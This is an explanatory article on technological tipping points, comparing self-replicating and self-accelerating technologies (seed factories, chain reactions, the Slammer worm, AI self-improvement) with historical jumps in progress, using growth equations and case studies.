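# Sudden tipping points from self-replicating and self-accelerating technologies, compared with slower technologies

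## What is a technological tipping point?

A technological tipping point is a threshold past which a change in technology keeps itself going without further outside effort. Most technologies stop spreading when people stop making and selling them. For example, a manufacturer has to build each tractor, a dealer has to sell it, and a farmer has to learn to run it. A smaller group of technologies, some real and some only proposed, would do part of this work themselves, by making copies of themselves or speeding up their own improvement. The usual candidates are nanomachines that build more nanomachines, gene drives (stretches of DNA that are passed to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring), mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules), factories that make factories, and AI systems that carry out AI research. Some people worry, and others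 hope, that one of these could change the world within months or years, whereas electricity took decades.

In everyday speech a tipping point is any moment when a small change makes a big difference, but researchers on climate and society use a stricter definition. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on thresholds in both, defines it as the point where change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating, with effects that are substantial, widespread, "frequently abrupt and often irreversible". The words "frequently" and "often" allow for tipping points that are slow or reversible.

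Tipping points result from positive feedback, a loop in which more of something causes still more of it. "Positive" describes the direction of the loop, and the results may be very harmful. *Positive Tipping Points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) compares the system to a ball in a valley. Balancing feedbacks, which resist change, hold the ball in place. Once the positive feedbacks outweigh them, the ball rolls into the next valley, where new balancing feedbacks hold it. Electric cars are one of the paper's main examples. As manufacturers build more cars and batteries, both become cheaper and better, so more drivers buy them. This gives investors a reason to build charging stations, which attract more drivers. A machine that copied itself would have a much shorter loop than electric cars, whose spread depends on buyers, firms and governments, any of whom can decline to take part.

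### Successors and generations

A thing that copies itself reaches the threshold when its reproduction number, the average number of successors each unit leaves, is exactly one. Epidemiologists use the same quantity. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015) defines it for a disease as the average number of new cases that each case causes. The table below starts with 1,000 units, and each generation replaces the one before it.

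| Successors per unit | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 590 | 349 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 1,611 | 2,594 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 1,024,000 |

A small change in the average number of successors, from 0.9 to 1.1, turns a population that is dying out into one that will grow until something stops it. Nuclear explosives work on the same principle. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape, and the average number of successors stays below one. Nielsen (2024) remarks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the Hiroshima bomb would have seemed very implausible to anyone who did not know this. Two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when brought together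 in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US navy's weapons well, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

The reproduction number has no clock in it. It measures growth per generation, and as Champredon and Dushoff point out, it carries no information about growth per day or per year. For that one also needs the generation time, the time from a unit's start to the start of its successors. If every generation takes the same time T, the two combine in a formula that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a 2026 study of two mosquito-borne viruses, applies to epidemics:

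R = e^(rT)

A growing quantity's doubling time is ln 2 / r, where r is its growth rate. This equals T × ln 2 / ln R, where R is the reproduction number and T is the generation time.

A population doubles in one generation if each unit leaves two successors, and in about 7.3 generations if each leaves 1.1. A microbe that left 1.1 successors every hour would double its numbers in a little over seven hours, while a factory that left two successors every ten years would take ten years. Both have passed the tipping point, but the microbe doubles about 12,000 times faster despite its much lower reproduction number, so only its growth would seem sudden.

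A reproduction number also changes over time. In an epidemic, each infectious person infects fewer others as the number of susceptible people falls. The common growth curves differ in how growth changes as the quantity increases.

### Four shapes of growth

Growth is linear when each period adds the same amount, however much has accumulated already:

N = N₀ + ct

N is the quantity at time t, N₀ is the quantity at the start, and c is the fixed amount added. A plant that makes 500 cars a week adds to the total this way.

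*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper on human population, showed that the other three shapes all follow from one equation. In each unit of time, a population grows by its size, N, multiplied by its productivity, a, which is births minus deaths per member, so dN/dt = aN. The shape depends on how a changes as N increases.

If productivity stays constant at some rate r, the result is exponential growth:

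N = N₀e^(rt)

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and a constant doubling time. It can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to twelve thousand years of population estimates and found roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. At that rate, the population took about three thousand years to triple.

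If productivity falls as numbers rise, because of crowding, hunger or predators, growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as a limit nears:

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the limit, and m is the time when N reaches half of K. The growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles and bacterial colonies in dishes fits this curve reasonably well.

If productivity rises with numbers, growth can be hyperbolic. The percentage rate itself climbs, so that each doubling takes less time than the last:

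N = C / (D − t)

C is a constant and D is the date at which the formula gives infinity. The doubling time is always half the time remaining until D. Starting a century before D, the quantity doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times before D.

Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that the human population grows hyperbolically because people communicate. Creatures that can only compete hinder each other as they multiply, but people can form coalitions and so may live better as their numbers grow. The hypothesis fitted 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7 percent. It put D, the date when the formula gives an infinite population, late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's full title included the date Friday, 13 November 2026, as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

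The predicted day has passed. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, noted that morning that a little over 8 billion people were alive. The 1960 formula gives 26 billion for 2020. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections were fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Yakovenko, with better data, finds a good hyperbolic fit from 1700 until 2000. Bradshaw (2026) dates the break much earlier, finding that the growth rate rose with the population until the 1950s but fell as the population rose from 1962. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Bradshaw tracks the growth rate and the others track the total population, which can stay near its old curve for decades after the growth rate starts to fall.

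According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs also interviewed, the loop broke because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility the model left out. The timing gives this some support. Bradshaw places the turn in 1962, eight years before humanity began to demand more than the planet's ecosystems could renew, so global scarcity is unlikely to have come first.

All real exponential growth ends too. A one-gram object that doubled in mass every day would outweigh the Earth on the 93rd day, but it would run short of material, energy or room long before that. The spread of a disease is similarly limited by the number of hosts, and sales of a product by the number of customers. Pierre-François Verhulst, the nineteenth-century mathematician who devised the S-curve equation, argued that growth in general must slow and finally stop as it exhausts its resources. Hyperbolic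 growth must end even sooner, because it would otherwise reach infinity by a fixed date.

Growth that eventually stops can still do damage. A forest fire also ends, but only once it has burned the forest. The practical question is how high the limit is compared with what people want to keep. Well before its midpoint, an S-curve is almost purely exponential, so early measurements cannot be used to tell whether the limit is near or far. Estimating the limit requires knowing what the technology consumes and what it cannot make for itself.

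### Three meanings of "sudden"

A technological change can be called sudden in three senses. The technology's capabilities can jump, which researchers call a discontinuity and measure by the number of years of earlier progress the jump equals. A working technology can also spread quickly through an economy, a process called diffusion. Finally, a technology can affect society by changing work, war, health or the living world too quickly for institutions to adjust.

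A recent example from AI shows that a new capability can be available for months before many people use it. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, extended what chatbots could do. Yet hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their first release, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Use of thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chose the appropriate model for the user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the release focused on usability, not a leap in capabilities.

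Norway's car market is a slower example of the same separation. Alkemade and colleagues date its tipping point for electric cars to around 2012, and a near-complete switch followed. Batteries had been getting better and cheaper worldwide, but Norway also gave buyers subsidies and privileges on the road, such as access to carpool lanes. British drivers could buy much the same cars, yet in 2025 their market was about where Norway's had been ten years earlier, so a jump in the technology cannot explain the gap.

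Effects on society may lag further behind. AI as Normal Technology describes several stages between a new capability and its effects, each with its own speed limit: turning the capability into a product, users learning to work with it, and organizations and laws changing to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. The argument is persuasive for anything that needs customers, but less so for an organism or a machine that could spread without them.

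### Where the question comes from

Concern about the pace of technology is older than any of these candidates. Nielsen traces it to a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann blamed the coming crisis on the rapidity of progress. The question in its present form goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He singled out nanotechnology and machine intelligence as "radically transforming technologies", and each could set off a runaway process. Bacterium-sized robots might feed on organic matter and copy themselves. A human mind transferred to a computer might improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If that process were sudden, Bostrom wrote, one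 such mind could become superhuman while everybody else stayed roughly where they were. This jump in capability would have enormous effects without the technology spreading at all. Researchers on humanity's long-term future care about this because societies learned to manage cars, epidemics and reactors by trial and error, and nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Bostrom also urged governments to try to have defences developed before weapons, and a fast runaway process would leave little time for that. His definition also covers slow processes. *Existential Risks* includes a category in which a civilization gradually loses what it values, and there too Bostrom thought that the only feasible remedy might be to keep the process from starting.

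## Which properties let a technology run away?

A technology can run away only if it makes its own successors, makes them faster than it loses them, and finds enough material to keep going. Engineers, biologists and chemists have each worked out part of what that takes. Their results, put together, give five conditions:

1. The technology's output includes everything it needs as input (closure).
2. Each unit leaves more than one successor, after losses.
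3. The generation time is short.
4. There is a large stock of whatever the technology consumes, and it can reach that stock.
5. No step in the cycle waits for a scarce part or a human decision.

Bacteria in fresh broth meet all five. A tractor, which cannot build even part of another tractor, fails at closure.

### Can a machine copy itself at all?

People long doubted that machines could copy themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, collects the usual objections. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line makes cars, but no number of cars will make an assembly line. Another was that a machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so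 on forever.

Von Neumann answered both objections in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He imagined a machine in a reservoir with many floating spare parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates any description. A control unit runs the constructor to build a new machine, runs the copier to duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and then releases that machine.

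If the machine is given a description of its own constructor, copier and control unit, it builds a second set of all three and adds a copy of the description, so the result is identical to the original. This avoids an infinite regress because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, so the description does not have to describe itself. Von Neumann remarked that the description has roughly the function of a gene, two years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He also saw that a random change to the description would act as a mutation. Most such changes would stop the machine from working, but some would alter only a by-product, and the altered machine would go on copying itself.

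Von Neumann thought the assembly-line objection was partly right. Below some minimum level of complexity, a machine can probably make only machines simpler than itself, but above that level it can make machines that are equally complex or more so. He did not calculate that level.

Freitas and Gilbreath point out that his proof leaves a practical gap, because it assumes the machine is supplied with fairly sophisticated parts. If the supplied parts are close enough to a finished machine, self-replication becomes trivial. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot could easily "reproduce". Whether a machine can copy itself therefore depends on what it starts with.

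### Closure

The NASA team proposed a 100-tonne seed factory that could start from lunar soil. Mining robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would extract the elements, other sections would make and assemble parts, and a canopy of solar cells would power everything. The team asked whether such a factory could achieve three kinds of closure: handling all the matter, generating all the energy and supplying all the control needed for its own construction. The first condition on the list comes from this question.

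The team assumed that the factory could make its own weight in new machinery every year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same design at a conference, called the one-year figure a trial value and the component figures crude estimates. The team's growth table, excerpted below, begins with a year of unpacking.

| Working years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if they pool their work |
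|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1,835,426 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 272,401,372 |

Pooling speeds growth because new machines start work as soon as they are ready, before the rest of their factory is built. The number of factories then multiplies by about 2.72 a year instead of 2, just as money grows faster when interest compounds continuously. The team calculated that, with pooling, 18 working years of growth would bring annual output to about 4 billion tonnes, roughly that of all human industry at the time. The table matches those 18 working years to 36 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the lunar night.

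All of these figures assume complete closure. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that only 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable, even for factories that did not have to copy themselves. The remainder consisted of "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

If a system makes a share C of its own mass (its closure), each imported tonne supports 1 / (1 − C) tonnes of growth, a formula that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits to an engineer named Friedman. At 96 percent closure, a factory that imports one tonne of vitamin parts a year can add 25 tonnes a year however large it becomes, so its growth is linear. At 99 percent closure it can add 100 tonnes a year, which is faster but still linear.

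The system can keep doubling only if its imports double too. A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tonnes of vitamin parts for its first copy. Ten doublings later, the next round of copying takes 4,096 tonnes, and after another ten it takes more than 4 million. Long before then, supply from factories on Earth would limit how fast the lunar factories could grow.

The last few percent of closure also require the most raw material. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements like that of US industry. In every case, 90 percent closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Machinery raises a similar problem, because each machine added to fill a gap in production has its own parts, which may require still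 more machines. The design eventually closes if each part requires fewer than one new part on average, and otherwise never does. Nobody knew, though, how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper for a self-copying factory to produce 90 to 95 percent of what it needs and import the rest. The cheapest version might therefore be one that cannot run away, because it depends on those imports. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler later proposed leaving such gaps for safety, and called systems that need substantial outside help to copy themselves "autoproductive".

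### Losses and speed

For the second condition, Freitas and Merkle apply the births-minus-deaths rule to machines, as von Foerster and colleagues did to people. If each machine starts two copies of itself in its lifetime, the population will die out if more than half of the copies fail before they can do the same.

Most replicating systems have many parts, and each part has to increase. *Topological bounds on the dynamical growth rate of chemical reaction networks* (Gagrani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for chemical systems, adapted from von Neumann's model of how fast an economy can expand. For each substance, the test divides the amount the network produces by the amount it uses up. The lowest ratio limits the whole network, so the test uses the mix of reactions that makes the lowest ratio as high as possible. In a network where A turns into B and B turns into two As,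 the amount of A doubles in two steps, so the best ratio is the square root of two, or about 1.41 per step.

If the best ratio is one or less, the network cannot grow, however fast its reactions run. A ratio above one makes growth possible but does not guarantee it. In a constantly flushed tank, for example, the network must also grow faster than the fluid washes it away.

The third condition comes from epidemiology. The relation R = e^(rT), between the reproduction number R, the growth rate r and the generation time T, can be turned round:

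growth rate = ln(R) / T

A machine that survives after making a copy counts here as one of its own successors, so a lunar factory that makes one copy a year has an R of 2. A short cycle usually matters more than making many copies per cycle. Raising R from 2 to 4 doubles the growth rate, and so does halving T, but making several copies at once usually takes longer. If two copies take twice as long as one, making them together lowers the growth rate from 0.69 to 0.55 per cycle of the original length, so replicators multiply fastest when each makes one copy at a time.

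The formula assumes that every generation takes the same time. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains that the exact relation between R and the growth rate depends strongly on how generation times vary. Successors that arrive early produce their own successors sooner, which speeds up growth. With an R of 2 and an average generation time of one year, the growth rate is 0.69 a year if all successors arrive after exactly one year, but 1.0 if their arrival times follow an exponential distribution, with many early and a few very late.

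Size has a large effect on generation time. Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 species and nine real or proposed machines and found that replication time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. Their trend line gives a bacterium a little under an hour and a 100-tonne object ten years, so NASA's one-year factory would be ten times faster than the trend. They caution that a rule for living things may not hold for machines. Still, the range is enormous. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which is 20 years at one per year and less than six hours at one every 1,000 seconds. (Freitas and Merkle give two and a half days for the second case, apparently a slip by a factor of ten.)

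### Stock and bottlenecks

Freitas and Merkle's book also gives the fourth condition. They write that exponential growth continues only while replicators have abundant material, energy and information, somewhere to put their waste, room to move, and freedom from predators and other causes of early death.

Even a large stock of resources can be out of reach. If hexagonal factories spread across a plain by building copies next to themselves, those in the middle are soon surrounded and have nowhere to build. Only the factories at the edge can still multiply, so growth slows from exponential to quadratic. The NASA team replied that transport routes through the complex could keep the interior supplied.

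Even then, the factories would soon run out of room. About 3 billion seed factories would cover the Moon. The pooled factories in the table above number 272 million after 20 working years, less than a tenth of that, but at the same rate they would cover the Moon about two and a half working years later.

The fifth condition draws on two of the NASA team's requirements. The first was that the factory make every part fast enough as well as in sufficient numbers, since one slow part delays the whole copy. The second was that the factory be controlled, and the team considered doing this from Earth, either by remote operation or with human supervisors over the computers. Human attention then becomes another vitamin part. If each new factory needs one approval, and a control room can give 100 approvals a year, the system can add at most 100 factories a year, no matter how many it already has.

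### Copying compared with improving

In the examples so far, each copy works at the same speed as the original, so the millionth lunar factory takes a year to copy itself, just as the first did. A self-accelerating technology gets faster with each generation. Freitas and Gilbreath described a mild form of this in ordinary industry: once automated factories make the components of automated factories, each generation becomes cheaper to build than the last. Suppose that each generation also takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from one year. The first ten generations would take about six and a half years, and the infinitely many generations after them would fit into the next three and a half.

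The smooth version starts from a growth law that Freitas and Merkle give for replicators in general, in which growth is proportional to the population raised to some power. A power of one gives exponential growth. A power below one gives slower growth, and some artificial chemical replicators do grow this way, with a power of one half. For a power slightly above one, write it as 1 + ε, with ε greater than zero:

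dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, k is a constant, and the percentage growth rate is k·x^ε, which rises as x rises. Collecting the x terms on one side and integrating from a starting size x₀ gives

(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = k·t

As x grows without limit, x^(−ε) shrinks to zero. The left side then equals x₀^(−ε) / ε, which is a finite number, so x reaches infinity at a finite time:

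t = 1 / (ε·k·x₀^ε)

The time to infinity is 1/(ε·r₀), where r₀ = k·x₀^ε is the starting growth rate. If that rate is 10 percent a year, the time is ten years when ε is 1 and a century when ε is 0.1. The curve for ε = 1 is the one that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to human population. The next table compares the weaker feedback, ε = 0.1, with exponential growth from the same start.

| Year | Exponential growth, 10% a year | Hyperbolic growth, ε = 0.1 |
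|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 50 | 148 times | 1,024 times |
| 90 | 8,103 times | 10 billion times |

After a decade the two curves differ by less than 6 percent. That is smaller than the typical error in von Foerster's population fit, so one could hardly tell them apart with ten years of data.

As with human population, growth has to fall below the hyperbolic curve before the formula reaches infinity. How much the acceleration matters before then depends on how much room there is to grow. If the limit is a thousand times the starting size, exponential growth at 10 percent gets there in 69 years and the hyperbolic version in 50, by which time its growth rate has only doubled, to 20 percent. With room for a millionfold increase, the times are 138 and 75 years, and the growth rate reaches 40 percent. When self-improvement is weak and the limit is close, the result looks like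 a strong boom. Anything like an explosion requires a large ε or a distant limit, and the improvements may run out first, since a factory, for example, can't shorten its cycle below the time its castings take to cool.

### The Chicago reactor, 1942

The first nuclear reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's group assembled in Chicago in the autumn of 1942. The neutrons inside it multiplied by the same chain reaction as in a bomb, although the pile did not copy itself. Fermi (1952) called the key quantity the "reproduction factor" in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*.

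A larger pile lost a smaller share of its neutrons, so the factor rose with each layer. Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading was 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 470 at 36 layers and 12,400 at 54. Fermi used these figures to calculate a quantity that would fall to zero at the threshold, and plotted it against the number of layers. The plot showed that it would reach zero at about the 56th layer, so the group knew where the tipping point was before they crossed it. They stopped building at the 57th.

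On 2 December the group withdrew the strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. With all of them out, the factor was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. (The two minutes Fermi also mentions is the time in which the intensity grew 2.72-fold.) To run the pile, an operator pulled out the last strip, waited a few minutes for the intensity to reach the desired level, pushed the strip back to about the critical position, and then moved it a centimetre or two occasionally. According to the Nuclear Museum, the first run reached half a watt. Ten days later the group raised the power to about 200 watts and stopped there to keep radiation outside the building at a safe level.

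The growth was this slow only partly because the factor was so close to one. Most neutrons have a generation time of about 0.00005 seconds in a worked example from the US Department of Energy's handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. At that speed, even a factor of 1.0006 would double the intensity 17 times a second. But in the same example, 0.65 percent of neutrons have a generation time of about 12.5 seconds, because they come from the decay of fragments that fission leaves behind. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to 0.08 seconds. Using that average as T, the growth rate ln(R) / T corresponds to a doubling time of about a minute and a half. That is reasonably close to the minute Fermi observed, given that the handbook's figures are not for his pile.

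The delay protects the operators only while the chain depends on the late neutrons, which, with the handbook's figures, it does up to a factor of about 1.0065. Above that, the fast neutrons can sustain the chain alone, and the long generation time no longer slows the growth. At 1.01, the intensity would double about every hundredth of a second. A wartime paper from Los Alamos, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, described such a chain as explosive in character. Raising the factor by less than 1 percent would have made the growth thousands of times faster, too fast for anyone to push a cadmium strip back in time.

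At 200 watts, the pile split about a fifth of a milligram of uranium a day from a supply of several tonnes, so it would not have run out of fuel soon enough to stop a runaway reaction. The group controlled the reaction through neutron losses. Any one of the cadmium strips could bring the multiplication factor below one, and automatic safety rods would drop in if the intensity rose too high. Delayed neutrons slowed the reaction's growth enough for both people and rods to act in time.

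### The Slammer worm, 2003

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in a first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), and a longer article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all.

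Slammer met all five conditions. Its code was only 376 bytes long and fitted, with its addressing information, into a single packet, which was all an infected machine had to send to infect another. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average to random internet addresses, and nearly all of them missed vulnerable machines. But with 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, each infected machine would still infect another about every 14 seconds, and the number infected would double roughly every ten seconds. The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds would imply nearer 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits Moore and colleagues' remark that the true number may have been well above 75,000.

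Code Red, a worm from 2001, also picked addresses at random, but it had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could send itself. Because of this wait, its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes, about 260 times more slowly than Slammer's. A slower worm can still infect more machines, however. Code Red infected more than 359,000, several times as many as Slammer, because more machines were vulnerable to it.

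Slammer's growth slowed before it ran out of vulnerable machines, because its own traffic crowded the network. After about three minutes it was sending 55 million packets a second across the internet, about as many as 14,000 infected machines would have sent at the early rate. Later infections had to compete with earlier ones for the same connections.

People played almost no part in stopping the Slammer worm. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but Slammer had reached almost every vulnerable machine long before the first blocks. The only human measure that could have limited the outbreak was installing the patch Microsoft had released the year before, which the owners of the infected machines had not done.

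Slammer did modest damage for a worm that had infected nearly every machine it could. The flood of traffic led to cancelled flights, put cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. But the worm carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything, so most of the harm came from congestion. Its author chose to leave such instructions out, and the worm's method of spreading didn't require that choice. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a worm could also stop sending packets once it had infected everything it could reach. They estimated that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

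## How often has technology jumped suddenly in the past?

Katja Grace and other researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, spent about five years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with later updates) shows that a technology can jump without copying itself or speeding up its own improvement.

### Measuring a jump in years

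The group sized each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress. Five years have passed anyway, so the jump counts as 95 years. For a trend that grows exponentially at a rate r, the calculation is

jump = ln(x₁ / x₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

where x₀ and t₀ are the size and date of the last record, and x₁ and t₁ are those of the new one. The group called a jump large if it came to at least 100 years. They called it robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, which excluded jumps in data too sparse or erratic to extrapolate.

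According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the search for discontinuous progress began with about ninety suggestions. Some came from social media, some from readers seeking a bounty, and some from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then set aside many suggestions because they found no historical data for them.

In 21 case studies covering 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, produced by 63 separate events. Ten of the events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one of these. Because the researchers picked cases that looked sudden, 32 percent is a rough upper bound on how common such jumps are in technology generally. It is rough partly because they followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

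The table gives AI Impacts' figures for the ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
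| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

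### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. In each case the winning technology already existed but had lacked the range.

In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic to Ireland in a modified bomber at about four times the record speed of ocean liners, which had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that this jump happened because aircraft could finally fly far enough to cross the ocean, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and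 an Atlantic crossing was about 1,600 miles. By the time aircraft could fly that far, their speed had been improving for sixteen years, so the record for crossing the Atlantic rose by all of that improvement at once.

A ballistic missile has to be fast to cross an ocean at all. It coasts without power for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its range depends on its speed. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the launch angle that needs the least speed is 45 degrees. The missile's speed over the ground is then

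v = √(gR / 2)

where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives. The previous record for delivering a military payload was 288 knots, by aeroplane. Rockets that fell short of the far shore did not enter the record, however fast they flew, so the first one to get across was bound to beat it by a huge margin unless aeroplanes had sped up enormously in the meantime. The Soviet R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots.

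Grace argues that anyone watching both trends could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the speed needed for intercontinental range was easy to calculate. Fermi's group in Chicago had made a similar forecast when they plotted the layer at which their pile would reach its threshold.

The telegraph already worked on land before 1858, but nobody had laid a working cable across the ocean. The first cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and failed within weeks. The fastest ships took over a week, so the cable was a great advance for short messages, but a ship would still have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The size of the jump therefore depends on using a 140-character message as the test. AI Impacts also tracked how much information people could send and how far, and on that measure found no jump of even ten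 years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

### Extravagant projects

Some records jumped because somebody decided to build something enormous. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, and at its launch it was about six times larger by volume than any other ship. As far as Grace can tell, Brunel built it because he thought it would be good. There was never enough demand for the voyage, and the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it. The buyers used it to lay the second Atlantic telegraph.

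The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres high, while the tallest known structure before it was about 13 metres. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and it wore out its barrels. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

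Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, also says that for many of the ship and building records, the materials and methods were available and somebody had the means and the desire to use them. The George Washington Bridge only partly fits this pattern. It connects New York City with New Jersey and carries more motor traffic than any other bridge, so an unusually long span was worth paying for. But its designer also relied on a new and unconfirmed theory, which allowed a deck much thinner for its length than those of other long suspension bridges.

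### New physics

In the two remaining cases, scientists had found something new in nature. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, by weight, to about twice its power. The plutonium bomb of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, even though this figure includes the weight of the whole bomb and the earlier ones only that of the explosive.

The other case is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related ceramic did so above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

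Theory helped to make the first nuclear weapons so powerful. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, an online debate about AI, contrasts them with steam engines. Thomas Savery invented a commercial engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits an engine's efficiency, so early engineers had to work by trial and error. The bomb's designers could calculate the maximum yield in advance. The commenter also thinks the first bombs were close to the physical optimum, given the infrastructure of the time. That is harder to accept, because by 1960 the best weapons had about 5 million times the power of TNT, roughly a thousand times that of the first bombs.

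### Why the chain reaction does not explain the jump

Of the ten, only nuclear weapons depend on a self-amplifying process for their distinctive effect, and that process did not cause the jump in explosive power, as *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues. The jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and there was no energy source in between for weapons makers to use first. A chain reaction explains why a lump of plutonium can go from nearly inert to exploding in an instant, but chemical explosives use chain reactions too, so it does not explain why the best explosives of 1945 were thousands of times more powerful than those of 1940.

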